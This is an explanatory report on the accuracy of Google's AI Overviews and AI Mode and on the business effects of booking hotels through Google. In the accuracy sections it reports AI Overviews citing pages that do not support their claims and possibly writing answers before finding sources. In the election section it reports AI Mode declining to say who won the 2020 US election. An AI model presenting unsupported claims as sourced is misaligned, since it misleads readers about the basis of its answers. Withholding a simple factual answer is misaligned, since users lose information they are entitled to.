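Researchers mainly test these answers either by asking questions whose answers they already know or by checking whether the cited pages support the answer. An AI Overview can pass one test and fail the other, so a figure like "91% accurate" is hard to interpret without knowing which test the researchers used.

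### False claims and unsupported claims

According to one AI Overview in the sample that Xu and colleagues collected, tickets for the 2026 Coachella music festival were available on the ticketing site AXS. The cited pages named the festival's own site and StubHub, among others, but none mentioned AXS. The claim could still be true, but the cited pages don't support it.

Another AI Overview wrongly described Artemis II, NASA's crewed Moon mission, as orbiting the Moon. A reader could have found the error by opening one of the Overview's own sources, which explained that the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without going into orbit.

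AI answers can also repeat false claims from their sources. Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, wrote a blog post about an imaginary hot-dog-eating championship in South Dakota and ranked himself first. A day later, Google listed him first among tech journalists known for eating hot dogs and cited his fictional win, according to the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation. Google replied that its ranking and spam protections also cover the AI features, and that most such examples are "unrealistic searches that people wouldn't actually do".

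### What the study of 55,393 queries found

When a trending query produced an AI Overview, Xu and colleagues' crawler clicked "Show more" to capture the full text. Their results therefore cover the text that an expanded AI Overview now shows without a click, although they collected their data months before the August change.

How often an AI Overview appeared depended heavily on the wording, length and subject of the query:

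| Type of query | Share with an AI Overview |
|---|---|
| Starts with "how" | 84.3% |
| Starts with "why" | 73.4% |
| Starts with "who" | 47.9% |
| Six or more words | 58.1% |
| Two words | 3.4% |
| Hobbies and leisure | 46.1% |
| Health | 26.6% |
| Travel and transport | 8.7% |
| Politics | 7.5% |

The low rate for politics fits Google's stated caution about sensitive topics. Health is sensitive too, but its rate was about twice the average. About half the queries were about sport, and some of the other subjects had only a few hundred, so their rates are less certain.

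The researchers then used a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, to split the AI Overviews into 98,020 claims of one fact each. The model compared every claim with the full text of the pages the AI Overview cited. Two people checked 100 of its verdicts and agreed with 98.

| Verdict | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| A cited page clearly supports the claim | 84.6% |
| The cited pages support it only in broader terms | 4.4% |
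| No cited page mentions it | 7.0% |
| A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% |
| The cited pages disagree with each other | 1.4% |

About 11% of claims lacked proper support. Every claim had support in 42% of AI Overviews, while fewer than half of the claims did in about 3% of them.

The true share is probably lower than 11%. The researchers didn't read cited pages on Facebook, YouTube and other social platforms, which may have contained some of the missing facts. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the AI Overviews that cited them, the share would fall to about 5.3%. Weather claims were also hard to check because Google took temperatures and forecasts from live data, and the numbers had changed by the time the researchers downloaded the cited page.

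Google says AI Overviews "generally don't hallucinate in the ways that other LLM experiences might". An error rate of 5% to 11% is consistent with that, but at that rate a typical AI Overview, with about 13 claims, contains roughly one that its sources don't support. Google does not appear to have replied publicly to the study.

### Which sites supply the answers

The typical AI Overview in the same study cited eight pages. YouTube accounted for 5.5% of all citations, Wikipedia for 4.4%, and Facebook and Instagram for just under 4% each. USA Today, at 2.8%, was the most cited news site.

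On average, 29.8% of the sites cited in an AI Overview were missing from the first page of ordinary results for the same query. Only 31.5% were among the first five results. The missing sites scored slightly higher than the rest on a credibility scale based on ratings by experts and the public.

AI Overviews cite more credible sites than ordinary search returns across the whole first page, but not more credible than the first three results. The sites they cite scored 0.73 out of 1 for credibility, while the first page of ordinary results scored 0.61, partly because half of those links led to social media and similar platforms. The first three results scored 0.75, slightly more than the AI Overview's sources for the same queries. Most people don't read the whole page, and someone who used to click the first link and now reads the summary has probably not moved to better sources.

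Xu and colleagues found little connection between a source's credibility and whether the AI Overview's claims matched the source.

At least 50.6% of the cited pages carried display advertising, ranging from 27% in travel and transport to 63% in hobbies and leisure. These pages earn advertising money when people visit them, so a site can supply the facts for an answer and be cited, but earn nothing from most of the people who read the answer. Google's own ads appeared on 2.2% of the results pages with an AI Overview, but the sample contained few of the shopping searches that attract most ads.

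### Questions with known answers

The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI startup, to run the best-known test of factual accuracy. Oumi used 4,326 questions from SimpleQA, OpenAI's benchmark of short factual questions. It ran them in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. Accuracy rose from 85% to 91%.

The citations got worse over the same period. In October, 37% of the correct answers linked to pages that didn't fully support them, compared with 56% in February. The share of answers that were both correct and fully supported therefore fell from about 54% to 40%.

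One AI Overview said Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, but the museum opened in 1986. The answer cited a Facebook post that didn't give the date, a travel blog that was vague about it, and a Wikipedia page that gave both years. Another AI Overview linked to the Classical Music Hall of Fame's list of members, which includes the cellist Yo-Yo Ma, but claimed there was no record of his induction.

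Google said the test had "serious holes" because the benchmark contains errors and doesn't reflect what people search for. The second point is fair, since the benchmark includes questions few people would ask, such as which year a cellist joined a hall of fame. But Oumi used the same benchmark both times, so mistakes in it can't easily explain why the citations got worse. Oumi also used AI to check the answers, which adds some errors.

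Google's objection is stronger against the article's estimate that AI Overviews give tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Five trillion searches a year is about 570 million an hour, and 9% of that is 51 million, so the estimate seems to be based on every search showing an AI Overview. If 42% of searches showed one, as in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, the figure would be about 22 million, and even that would hold only if ordinary searches were as difficult as the test questions.

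### Health questions

*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough and most recent test of health answers. It submitted 3,611 questions to Google between 16 and 18 September 2026, a few weeks after the August expansion. The questions came from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark in which doctors list what a good answer to each question should and shouldn't contain.

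An AI Overview appeared for 96.4% of the questions. On average, the AI Overviews scored 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. Most of the lost accuracy points were for missing content, not false statements. When a question called for emergency care, 94.9% of the AI Overviews recommended it with the right urgency.

The errors could be serious. For 2,065 of the AI Overviews, doctors had listed in advance specific false or harmful claims to avoid, and 22.2% of these Overviews made at least one of them. An example is advising a blood test every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days.

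Completeness scores are harder to interpret because the doctors wrote their lists for chatbots, whose replies tend to be longer than an AI Overview. The questions were also long, with a median of 31 words, though the main results held among the shorter ones.

Cited pages supported only an estimated 56.7% of the cited statements, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Factual claims with no citation made up 20.8% of all statements. In one case, when a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head, the AI Overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of its cited pages recommended.

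Xu and colleagues found support for 94.8% of health claims, more than in any other subject, but they had only 74 health AI Overviews and much simpler queries. They also checked one fact at a time, whereas Agnoli and colleagues checked statements that averaged about 40 words, many of which probably contained several facts. If a statement has five facts and each independently has an 89% chance of being supported, all five will be supported only 56% of the time. Unsupported facts probably cluster together, which would make the effect smaller, but the two results are still closer than they look.

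Perhaps the most surprising result was that AI Overviews whose statements matched their sources scored no better on the doctors' criteria than those whose statements didn't. The 320 without any sources also scored about the same as the rest. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that Gemini may be answering largely from its training, or writing the answer first and then looking for pages that fit. Either would conflict with Google's account that the content comes from the retrieved pages. The researchers can't tell which explanation is right, and the sources themselves may be out of date. Google does not appear to have commented on this study either.

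In January 2026, the Guardian investigated health answers in AI Overviews and found misleading summaries of the normal range for liver blood tests, which depends on factors such as age and sex. Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) confirmed that Google removed the AI Overviews for those queries, but IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* (2026) reported that slightly different wording could still produce one. Google said it doesn't comment on individual removals but acts when summaries lack context.

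The Guardian also reported that AI Overviews showed no health warnings when people first saw the advice, and Google did not deny this (carried by the Irish Examiner as *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*). An expanded AI Overview may now show the warning without a click, but below a longer answer.

A search-optimisation company studied German health searches and found that AI Overviews cited YouTube more than any other site, and that only 36% of the pages they cited were in Google's top ten results. eWEEK's *YouTube Leads Google AI Overviews Citations for Health Queries* reports Google's reply that licensed doctors and health authorities also publish on YouTube. They do, but counting citations by website doesn't show how many of the cited videos came from doctors or health authorities.

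Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, tested AI Overviews and AI Mode with child accounts. It ran more than 2,600 searches and reported inaccurate information and poor handling of mental health crises. Google disputed the findings (Bonggolto, 2026, *Google Search AI is under fire after safety report slams its safeguards*).

### Political and news searches

Shir Weinbrand, a doctoral student at the Australian research centre ADM+S, examined more than 17,000 Google results pages for political and news searches. Nearly half had an AI Overview, according to the ADM+S Centre's *Google AI search summaries vary across political and news searches, study finds* (2026). Xu and colleagues found AI Overviews for only 7.5% of political queries, but they studied trending searches in the United States. Weinbrand's searches came from Australia between April and June 2025 and included long-running political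 issues.

Searches about issues tended to produce long, structured answers, often without prominent links beside the text, while searches about political news produced shorter ones. For some searches, particularly about politicians, Google displayed a message that no AI Overview was available, without giving a reason. Weinbrand concludes that AI Overviews are "neither uniform nor neutral", but the study examined their presence and format and did not measure their accuracy.

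Kateryna Kasianenko, Ashwin Nagappa and Caroline Gardam, also at the centre, describe in *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories* (Ramsay, 2026) how they tested what happens when the searcher's words suggest belief in a conspiracy theory. In January 2026 they searched for "chemtrails", the belief that aircraft trails are part of a secret programme, and for "15-minute cities", a planning idea that some people see as a plot to control residents.

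Most AI Overviews rejected the theories, but they often called them misinformation without explaining why. Of the overviews on 15-minute cities, 12.5% presented false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. A search for "15 minute city segregation" could produce a very different answer from a search for "15-minute cities". Google replied that AI Overviews aim to "match content from the web to the words in your query" and that the vast majority are accurate. This matching helps explain the problem, because a search that contains a false assumption will match pages that share it. The ordinary results also included videos and posts that promoted the theories.

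According to Renascence's *Google AI Overviews on Elections Found Inconsistent, Narrow* (2026), the non-governmental organisation AlgorithmWatch ran 4,480 election searches before three German state elections in September 2026. It found that AI Overviews appeared unpredictably and relied on a narrow range of sources. Reuter (2026) compares the results to roulette in *Informationsroulette bei den Landtagswahlen*.

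Google's AI answers were most accurate on American voters' practical questions. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) found that the share of answers with a factual error fell from 6.9% in autumn 2025 to zero in early 2026. But 44.4% of answers about candidates for governor left out at least one candidate. From about 2 February, Google replaced many of the written answers with lists of links, which removes the risk of a false summary but also removes the explanation. When States United asked Google's AI why, the answer mentioned making money, but this is weak evidence because a model may not have information about why its maker changed a product.

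The zero shouldn't be applied to elections in general. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) covers 151,872 answers from seven AI products, including AI Overviews and AI Mode. Accuracy varied substantially between products, and there were significant gaps between English and Spanish answers.

Sometimes the features give no answer when a simple one exists. In late October, AI Mode would not tell users in the United States who had won the 2020 presidential election, though it gave people in several other countries the correct answer. Google called this a technical gap. *Why Wouldn't Google's AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?* (Molloy, 2026) points out that outsiders can't check that explanation.

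### Travel answers and live prices

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether AI Mode gets hotel prices, availability or locations right, though one may exist. Evidence on AI Overviews is almost as limited. Xu and colleagues collected only 23 about travel and transport.

*Google AI Mode Only Shows Links To Google Flights* (Schwartz, 2026) describes a small test of the links in AI Mode's answers. Schwartz asked for flight information over a weekend, and every link led to Google Flights. The fares may have been correct, but travellers had to look elsewhere to compare them with an independent source.

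Accuracy results for health or history don't automatically apply to hotel prices, because Google gets hotel prices in a different way. AI Mode might list a Nashville hotel that costs $210 a night, has a pool and is a five-minute walk from the Ryman Auditorium.

The $210 would normally come from a seller's data feed. It could be out of date, entered incorrectly, or meant for a different room, date or number of guests. Google checks the price and availability again before it lets the traveller book, so most of these errors should be caught before anyone pays. They can still affect the choice of hotel. If an old price makes a cheaper hotel look expensive, the traveller may never select it, and Google then wouldn't recheck its price.

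The claim about the pool is more like those in the health and political studies. The model might take it from the hotel's website, an old review or a page about another hotel with a similar name, or add it without any source. The page could also be right about the pool but not mention that it is closed for repairs. The final check covers the price and availability, so it wouldn't catch these problems, and the traveller might discover them only on arrival.

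The walking time could come from map data or from the hotel's advertising, which may understate it. The text around live data can also contain mistakes. A model could receive the correct prices for three hotels and still match one price to the wrong hotel, or call the second-cheapest hotel the cheapest.

Anyone who tests live prices will face the same difficulty that Xu and colleagues had with the weather. A room that cost $210 when AI Mode answered may cost $240 an hour later, and a tester who checked then would count a correct answer as an error. Testers would need to record AI Mode's price and the seller's price at the same moment, for the same room, dates and guests, with taxes included. They could check the walking time on a map later, but they would probably have to call the hotel about the pool.

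## What does booking through Google change for hotels, booking sites and travellers?

The "Continue on Google" button changes where a traveller pays for a hotel room, but the seller is still the hotel company or an online travel agency. The effect on the hotel's earnings therefore depends mostly on which seller the traveller picks and how they would have booked without the button.

### How hotels sell rooms online

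The simplest route is a direct sale, in which the guest books on the hotel's website or by phone. The hotel keeps the full price but has to run the website and find its own guests.

Online travel agencies find guests for hotels and keep a commission on each booking. *Google Is Testing Direct Hotel Booking Links in AI Mode*, a post by the marketing agency SEO Sherpa, puts that commission at 15% to 25%. This range is only a rough guide, because hotels and travel agencies negotiate their rates privately.

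A price-comparison site, which the travel industry calls "metasearch", lists several sellers' prices for the same hotel and sends the traveller to one of them. It usually charges the seller for each click, whether or not the traveller books. Google's ordinary hotel search works this way too, although hotels and agencies have also been able to appear in it for free since March 2021, according to PhocusWire (2022).

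In a hypothetical example, a room costs $200 for one night, the agency's commission is 20%, and a click costs $1.50. One click in 20 leads to a booking, so the hotel pays for 20 clicks to win one guest.

| How the guest books | Cost of winning the guest | What the hotel keeps |
|---|---|---|
| On the hotel's website, without a paid click | $0 | $200 |
| On the hotel's website, after a paid click on a price-comparison site | $30 | $170 |
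| Through an online travel agency | $40 | $160 |

The table leaves out card fees, the cost of running a website and the royalties that a franchised hotel pays its chain.

The cost of clicks is the least predictable of these. If one click in ten led to a booking, the hotel would pay $15 for each booking, but if only one in 40 did, it would pay $60, which is more than the agency's commission. A hotel with a slow or confusing website may be better off letting an agency sell the room.

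The agency can also buy the click. At the same prices, Expedia would pay $30 to win the guest, take $40 in commission and have $10 left for its other costs. The hotel would still get $160.

### Where "Continue on Google" fits

A traveller who picks Hilton's own offer and pays on Google has made a direct booking. In the example, the hotel keeps $200 minus whatever Google charges. If the traveller picks Expedia's offer for the same room, Expedia takes its commission and the hotel keeps $160. Expedia would pay any charge from Google, though it might later try to recover the money from hotels.

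Google has not said whether it charges for these bookings. If Google took 10%, the hotel would keep $180, still more than it gets from a sale through the agency. A 20% charge would remove that advantage.

The "Continue on Google" button can help or hurt the same hotel. If ten guests who would have booked through an agency use the hotel's own offer on Google instead, the hotel earns $400 more, before any charge from Google. If ten guests who would have booked on the hotel's website use the agency's button because it is easier, the hotel earns $400 less.

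Hilton and Marriott can hope for the first outcome because they have connected their own booking systems to Google. An independent hotel without such a connection can have a link to its own website in the list, but only the agency's offer has the button. The guest can therefore pay most easily through the option that costs the hotel the most.

A hotel could still gain from guests who would otherwise have stayed somewhere else. Earning $160 for a room after commission is better than leaving it empty, and AI Mode might recommend a small hotel to someone who had never heard of it.

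### What Google has said about ranking and charges

Byers told PhocusWire at launch that sellers can't improve their position in AI Mode's hotel results by paying or by any other commercial means. He said the ranking depends most on what the user asked for, and then on "a variety of factors", which he did not list. He left open the possibility of advertisements later.

For the hotel trade, the order of sellers matters as well as the order of hotels. Byers was talking about how Google helps people find a hotel, and his answer doesn't clearly cover which seller comes first once a traveller has chosen a hotel. Google could rank hotels without taking payment and still show one seller's offer more prominently than another's.

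PPC Land points out that Google's announcement did not mention commissions, the criteria for ordering hotels, or whether sponsored listings could appear beside the booking options. It also did not explain how these bookings would appear in advertisers' records. Hotels often judge their advertisements by how many people click and then reach the confirmation page on the hotel's website. When a guest pays on Google, the hotel gets the booking but may not be able to connect it to an advertisement this way.

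Travolution's *Google officially integrates hotel booking into AI Mode* also found no information about the business model. The ten launch partners presumably know their own terms, but a hotel deciding whether to join has no public price to consult.

In November 2025, Farago said Google wanted to build something people would use first and work out how to make money from it later, according to Travel Weekly's *Hotel and flight bookings are coming to Google's AI Mode*. That is a normal way to develop a product, but it means Google's partners are helping to make the service popular when even they may not know what they will pay for it in a few years.

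Marriott's chief executive, Anthony Capuano, told analysts in February 2026 that the company was working with Google on a "priority search experience" in AI Mode, but did not explain what that meant. Hospitality Today took it to mean a privileged tier that Marriott could negotiate but most hotels could not.

The word "priority" alone does not show that Google favours Marriott's hotels. Capuano may only have meant that Marriott would get early access to the booking feature, which it did. If he meant a higher ranking, that would be hard to reconcile with what Byers said six months later.

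### What sellers keep and what they give up

Sellers have good reason to want fewer steps between choosing a room and paying for it. Someone on a phone may give up if they have to enter an address and card number on a hotel's website, or may go to Expedia, which already has those details. Google Pay gives Hilton's guests some of the same convenience. Hilton remains the merchant of record and gets the guest's booking details, so it can still treat the guest as its own customer.

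According to PPC Land, sellers lose "the screen at the moment of decision". On its own website, a hotel can offer a larger room or invite the guest to join its loyalty programme before they pay. Suppose, for illustration, that one guest in five normally adds a $30 breakfast at that point. If Google's screens don't offer it, the hotel loses an average of $6 a booking. The hotel can try to sell the breakfast later by email or at the front desk, but probably to fewer people.

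The hotel also learns less about how the guest decided. Google passes on the booking details but not the conversation, so, as Travolution notes, sellers can't use it to adjust their prices. This benefits travellers, since someone who has told AI Mode that they could spend $2,000 on a hotel in Nashville probably doesn't want the hotels to know.

Independent hotels seem to fare worse. None was among the ten launch partners, so they depend on agencies for the "Continue on Google" button. They give up the same contact with the guest and also pay commission. Google plans to let more hotels connect through the Universal Commerce Protocol, which could narrow the gap, but a small hotel would need a booking system that supports it.

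Price-comparison sites such as Kayak and Trivago earn money when travellers click through to a seller, but a traveller who compares hotels and pays inside AI Mode doesn't need to visit them. PPC Land makes the same point about travel publishers. A guide to Nashville could supply some of the facts in AI Mode's answer without getting a visit or a share of the booking.

### The pop-up that covered a cheaper room

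In Lluc B. Penycate's November screenshots, a pop-up promoted Expedia's "Continue on Google" offer at $170. Penycate wrote that the pop-up covered the hotel's own cheaper offer of $158, and that AI Mode had been using the new design since the week before.

This is one user's observation, and Schwartz's article about it includes no other sightings or reply from Google. The post also doesn't show whether both rates had the same cancellation terms. If Expedia's room was refundable and the hotel's was not, some travellers would reasonably pay the extra $12.

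If the terms were the same, both the traveller and the hotel would be worse off with Expedia's offer than with a direct booking. The guest would pay $12 more. At a 20% commission, Expedia would keep $34 and the hotel would receive $136, which is $22 less than the $158 from a direct sale. At commissions of 15% to 25%, the hotel would lose $13.50 to $30.50.

Nothing in Schwartz's report suggests that Expedia paid for the pop-up. The simplest explanation is that Google was promoting its own checkout, since Expedia's offer had the button and the hotel's did not. Schwartz guessed that Google wants to keep people on Google. Google may also have missed that the pop-up hid another price, since companies often test designs that turn out to have faults.

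Why this happens matters less to the hotel than how often it happens. If the pop-up always promotes a seller that has the button, it will regularly show an agency ahead of an independent hotel's own website. Byers had said at launch that Google's goal was to show "comprehensive results and let users have that choice". When the cheaper offer is in a list underneath the pop-up, Google meets that goal only for people who close the pop-up and look.

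The screenshots show that the new design can hide a better price, but not that it usually does. Someone with access to the design could check this fairly easily by searching for 50 independent hotels and recording every seller's price for the same room and cancellation terms before and after the pop-up appears.

### Why Google closed its earlier booking service

Google launched an earlier version of this arrangement, "Book on Google", in 2015. People were starting to use phones more than desktop computers to go online, and many travel companies' websites worked badly on small screens, so a form on Google was easier to complete.

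Travel companies then improved their websites. When Google announced it would close the hotel version, a spokesperson said "most people prefer to book directly on partner websites", including those of agencies. Google told PhocusWire that travellers and partners had rarely used it. The same thing seems to have happened with flights. Travel Weekly's *Google to phase out Book on Google for flights* reports that the service's share of Google flight bookings had declined, and that people booked more with airlines and agencies as those companies' mobile sites improved.

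Google would not tell PhocusWire how many sellers had joined or how many travellers had booked, so it is unknown how little people used the booking button. The marketing consultant Tutt wrote in *Analysing Googles New Booking Engine For Hotels And Vacation Rentals* (2019) that it remained to be seen how many hotels had signed up, even though joining was cheap. Low use doesn't prove that travellers disliked the button, since few hotels may have offered it.

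A year before the closure, Google had introduced free links to sellers' websites in its hotel search. It declined to say whether these links had reduced interest in Book on Google, but said it had moved resources to them.

Skift's *Google will no longer be a place to book travel* (2022) argued that Google closed its old booking service because it made too much money from travel advertising to want to compete directly with its biggest advertisers, and because it didn't want to deal with cancellations or stranded passengers. These reasons also fit the present arrangement, in which Google again leaves the sale and customer service to its partners. They don't fully explain the closure, though, since Google wasn't the seller under the old service either.

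The new service starts with stronger partners than Book on Google had, including the two largest online travel agencies and several of the biggest hotel chains. Book on Google mostly replaced one booking form with another, but a traveller who has spent ten minutes asking AI Mode about Nashville may also prefer to pay there.

Google now has competitors in AI travel booking. Travel Weekly notes that OpenAI launched apps inside ChatGPT in October 2025, with Expedia and Booking.com among the first partners, and that Perplexity, an AI search company, already offered hotel bookings. Google may therefore have more reason to persist this time, even if few people use the feature at first. But the original reason for paying on Google has largely gone, because most hotel websites now work well on phones.

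### What the travel companies have said

Shares in Booking Holdings and Expedia fell by 4% to 7% in November 2025, when Google said it was developing hotel and flight booking. Jake Fuller, an analyst at the investment bank BTIG, called the risk "overstated", according to Skift.

Glenn Fogel of Booking Holdings had made a similar argument about ChatGPT a few weeks earlier. In Skift's *Booking CEO on the ChatGPT-Hotel Risk*, he called the idea that hotels would use AI companies to bypass Booking "an overblown threat". He said that if a company could replace an agency just by listing hotels, Google would have done it long ago.

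This argument has some merit, because agencies have contracts with a very large number of hotels and deal with guests when things go wrong. But AI Mode could hurt Booking.com without replacing it. If more travellers chose Marriott's own offer because paying for it had become easier, Booking.com would lose its commissions on those bookings while still selling rooms at independent hotels.

Booking Holdings still argues that it has something AI companies lack. PYMNTS's *AI Can Plan the Trip but Booking Holdings Wants the Transaction* (2026), published three weeks before the launch, described the company as betting that the value lies in what happens after AI suggests a trip. On 1 October, the Japanese trade site トラベルボイス (Travel Voice) reported in *ブッキング・ホールディングスCEOが語るAI戦略* (2026) that CEO Fogel was pursuing five AI projects at once and saw trust as the company's competitive strength.

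Expedia's chief executive, Ariane Gorin, told CNBC on 5 November that AI agents could help people plan trips but had not yet changed customers' booking decisions. EconoTimes' *Expedia CEO Says AI Agents Have Yet to Change Booking Habits* (2026) reports that she also said AI tools might eventually offer their own travel services and compete for bookings. Expedia was building connections so that it would appear in these tools' results, and she expected travellers to keep wanting someone who could solve a problem with a booking.

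Expedia's shares fell by about 12% that day, but this is poor evidence about AI Mode because the company had just given a forecast slightly below what analysts expected. Gorin attributed the forecast to conditions in the Middle East and Europe, the American midterm elections and the timing of a sale.

Investors in travel companies are worried about Meta as well as Google. Booking Holdings and Expedia had both joined Google's launch. *How Booking Holdings and Expedia Are Taking Opposite Bets on AI Shopping* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that a new shopping agent from Meta unsettled both companies' shares, and that they responded to it in opposite ways.

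Hotel groups have sounded more hopeful. In October, when an analyst asked Wyndham's chief executive, Geoffrey Ballotti, about AI booking channels, he described early but promising adoption and said they could bring more direct bookings and reduce payments to third parties, according to a summary in FinancialContent's *5 revealing analyst questions from Wyndham’s Q3 earnings call* (2026). The summary gives no figures and doesn't mention Google, so he may have been speaking about AI agents in general.

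At the launch, Hilton's chief information officer, Michael Leidinger, told Hotel Dive only that the company was "dedicated to innovating to meet the changing needs of our guests".

Neither Google nor its partners appear to have published how many rooms people have booked through AI Mode. Booking Holdings sold 345 million room nights in the third quarter of 2026, 7% more than a year earlier, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Booking Holdings Q3 2026* (2026). Booking expected growth to slow to between 1% and 3% in the fourth quarter, citing weaker international travel and disruption in the Middle East. Expedia's gross bookings, the total value of the travel it sold, rose 11% in the third quarter.

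These totals can't show whether AI Mode had any effect. The service was available only in the United States and only for the last five weeks of the quarter, and some partners joined late. Even a million Booking Holdings room nights booked through it would have been about 0.3% of the company's total.

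## What does Google gain when searches and bookings stay on its pages?

Google earns money from Search mainly when people click ads. It earns nothing directly from clicks on organic results, so it can send fewer people to outside websites without losing much revenue. Hotel booking in AI Mode could cost Google money at first, because sellers don't pay for placement there and some travellers would otherwise have clicked an ad.

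### How a search earns money

Advertisers bid to appear on particular searches and usually pay only when someone clicks. Google's income therefore depends on how many searches people make, how often they click an ad, and how much advertisers pay for each click.

In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, searches that triggered an AI Overview led to roughly two ad clicks per 100 searches whether or not people saw the overview, though that estimate was imprecise. At a hypothetical $1.50 a click, Google would earn about $30 per 1,000 searches either way. AI Overviews reduced visits to websites by about 230 per 1,000 searches, but Google didn't charge for those visits.

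Google loses some ad income when websites lose readers, because it also sells ads on other companies' sites and apps and shares the income with them. According to the quarterly filing described in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026), the number of times these ads appeared fell by 14% in the third quarter of 2026, while their average price rose by 14%. Together, those changes imply about 2% less income. AdSense, which serves websites, shrank, while AdMob, which serves apps, grew. This pattern fits a drop in visits to websites, though publishers may also have shown fewer ads or switched to other ad sellers.

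This is a small loss for Google. Search brought in more than three times as much in the quarter as YouTube ads and ads on partner sites combined.

### The latest results

Alphabet's revenue from "Google Search and other" was $63.35 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 12% from a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Growth had been 17% in the fourth quarter of 2025 (Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*), 19% in the first quarter of 2026 (Pichai (2026), in *Q1 2026 earnings call*), and 17% in the second.

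On the October earnings call, an analyst asked why faster growth in searches wasn't producing faster growth in revenue. *Google Admits Its AI Search Makes Less Money Than Regular Search* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, said the rise of AI Mode had played a part "because of the lower monetization we were seeing in AI Mode". This means Google currently earns less from a search in AI Mode than from an ordinary one, though Schindler expected that to improve.

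AI Overviews seem to be different. Schindler told investors in 2025 that the overviews earned money at about the same rate as ordinary results, which is consistent with the experiment's finding on ad clicks.

Schindler said exchange rates were the largest cause of the slowdown. He also mentioned the end of a boost from the football World Cup and reduced advertising by Asian retailers after the European Union ended an exemption for low-value imports.

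The filing gives some support to his point about AI Mode. Paid clicks rose by 8% in the third quarter and the average price per click by 4%, together accounting for the 12% growth in revenue. Over the first nine months of the year, clicks rose by 11% and the price by the same 4%. Ad clicks were therefore growing more slowly just as Pichai reported that searches were growing at their fastest rate in five years. Exchange rates affect the dollar value of clicks, not their number. The count also includes clicks on ads in Gmail, Google Maps and Google Play, so it doesn't measure Search alone.

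AI Mode probably explains only a modest part of the slowdown. Similarweb estimated that it accounted for 6.8% of searches in October. Google's search revenue would be 3.4% lower than without AI Mode if that share held for Google as a whole, every AI Mode search replaced an ordinary one of average value, and AI Mode earned half as much per search. Much of that loss would already have been in the second-quarter figures.

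Alphabet's shares fell 12.6% the day after the call, their worst day since the company began trading in 2004, according to *Is AI Mode doomed?* (Rijo, 2026). Investors had other reasons to sell, including the $51.4 billion of capital spending Alphabet reported for the quarter, which left its free cash flow at minus $9.1 billion.

Search advertising revenue was still growing when its share of Alphabet's revenue fell below half for the first time. The share fell mainly because revenue from Google's cloud-computing business more than doubled, to $30.7 billion. *Google's Embrace of AI Is Backfiring Spectacularly* (Landymore, 2026) points out the drop in share, but claims more than these figures support.

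Landymore also cites a marketer, interviewed by the New York Times, who cut one client's monthly search ad spending from $2,000 to $500 and moved the money to services such as Reddit and Tubi. Other advertisers may be doing the same, but so far there have been enough bidders to push up the average price of a click.

### Advertisements in AI Overviews and AI Mode

Google began showing ads inside AI Overviews to US phone users in October 2024 and to US desktop users in May 2025. The ads are labeled "Sponsored", like other ads on the results page.

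Google formally introduced shopping ads in AI Mode on 11 February 2026, according to PPC Land. Sponsored listings appear within the generated answer, and a small label distinguishes them from the unpaid recommendations. Google presented more ad formats on 20 May at Google Marketing Live, its annual event for advertisers.

In October, Google extended AI Mode ads to ten more countries and announced "multi-turn ads" in the United States. A turn is one exchange in a conversation, so Google presumably bases these ads on more than the user's latest message.

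Schindler said many AI Mode searches come early in a decision. Someone who asks what Nashville is like in October hasn't decided to go, and a hotel will probably pay less to reach that person than to reach someone searching for a room near the Ryman Auditorium on a particular night. On 7 December, Nick Fox said Google was testing "discovery ads" for these early searches, according to EconoTimes' *Google Executive Says Search Query Growth Hit Five-Year High in Q3*.

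Conversations in AI Mode could eventually make some ads more valuable. A traveller who tells AI Mode their budget, dates and favourite music venue gives Google far more information for matching ads than one who searches for "hotels Nashville". Google hasn't shown that advertisers will pay more for ads matched this way.

### What a hotel booking is worth to Google

Byers told PhocusWire that hotel ads in AI Mode are "an area we'll experiment with", but gave no date or format. He said Google helps people find hotels in different ways: "Sometimes that's through the organic path. Sometimes that includes ads."

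In April, Google announced Search Campaigns for Travel, which brings together its separate hotel and flight ad formats. If hotel ads come to AI Mode, sellers may be able to buy them through the same campaigns.

Until then, the booking button may reduce Google's income from some travellers. In the earlier example of a $200 room, Google earned $30 from the clicks needed to win one guest. If the same guest books through an unpaid listing in AI Mode, Google loses that $30 unless it charges the seller another way. A 15% commission would replace it, but Google hasn't said whether it charges one.

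The loss would be smaller if many of these travellers would never have clicked an ad. Google also learns which conversations lead to a booking, which could help it sell ads later, though it has not said it plans to use the information that way.

### Three explanations for the August changes

Google says the changes make Search more useful. It said users found Search more helpful with expanded AI Overviews, and Byers described hotel booking as an attempt to establish a useful service. The claim is easier to believe for booking, since typing a card number into an unfamiliar hotel website on a phone is a nuisance. Google has not published its research on longer AI Overviews, and people in the experiment were just as satisfied when they saw no AI Overview.

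The growth in searches is weak evidence of better service. Pichai said in the spring that people like the AI features and are "coming back to Search more", but people can also search again or ask follow-up questions because an answer failed. The pop-up that covered a cheaper room in November is hard to explain as a service to the traveller, unless it was a mistake.

Google may also be defending itself against AI assistants that can search and help people buy things. Google announced its plans for hotel booking a month after Expedia and Booking.com apps arrived in ChatGPT, and Meta now has a shopping agent too. A traveller who plans and books a trip inside one of these services may never see a Google ad.

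The risk of losing searches to ChatGPT would explain why Google promotes AI Mode even though it earns less per search. Suppose 1,000 searches earn Google $30 in ordinary Search and $20 in AI Mode. If Google didn't offer AI Mode and more than a third of those searches went to ChatGPT, it would earn less than $20. Google would then be better off offering AI Mode, even if AI Mode never earned as much per search as ordinary Search.

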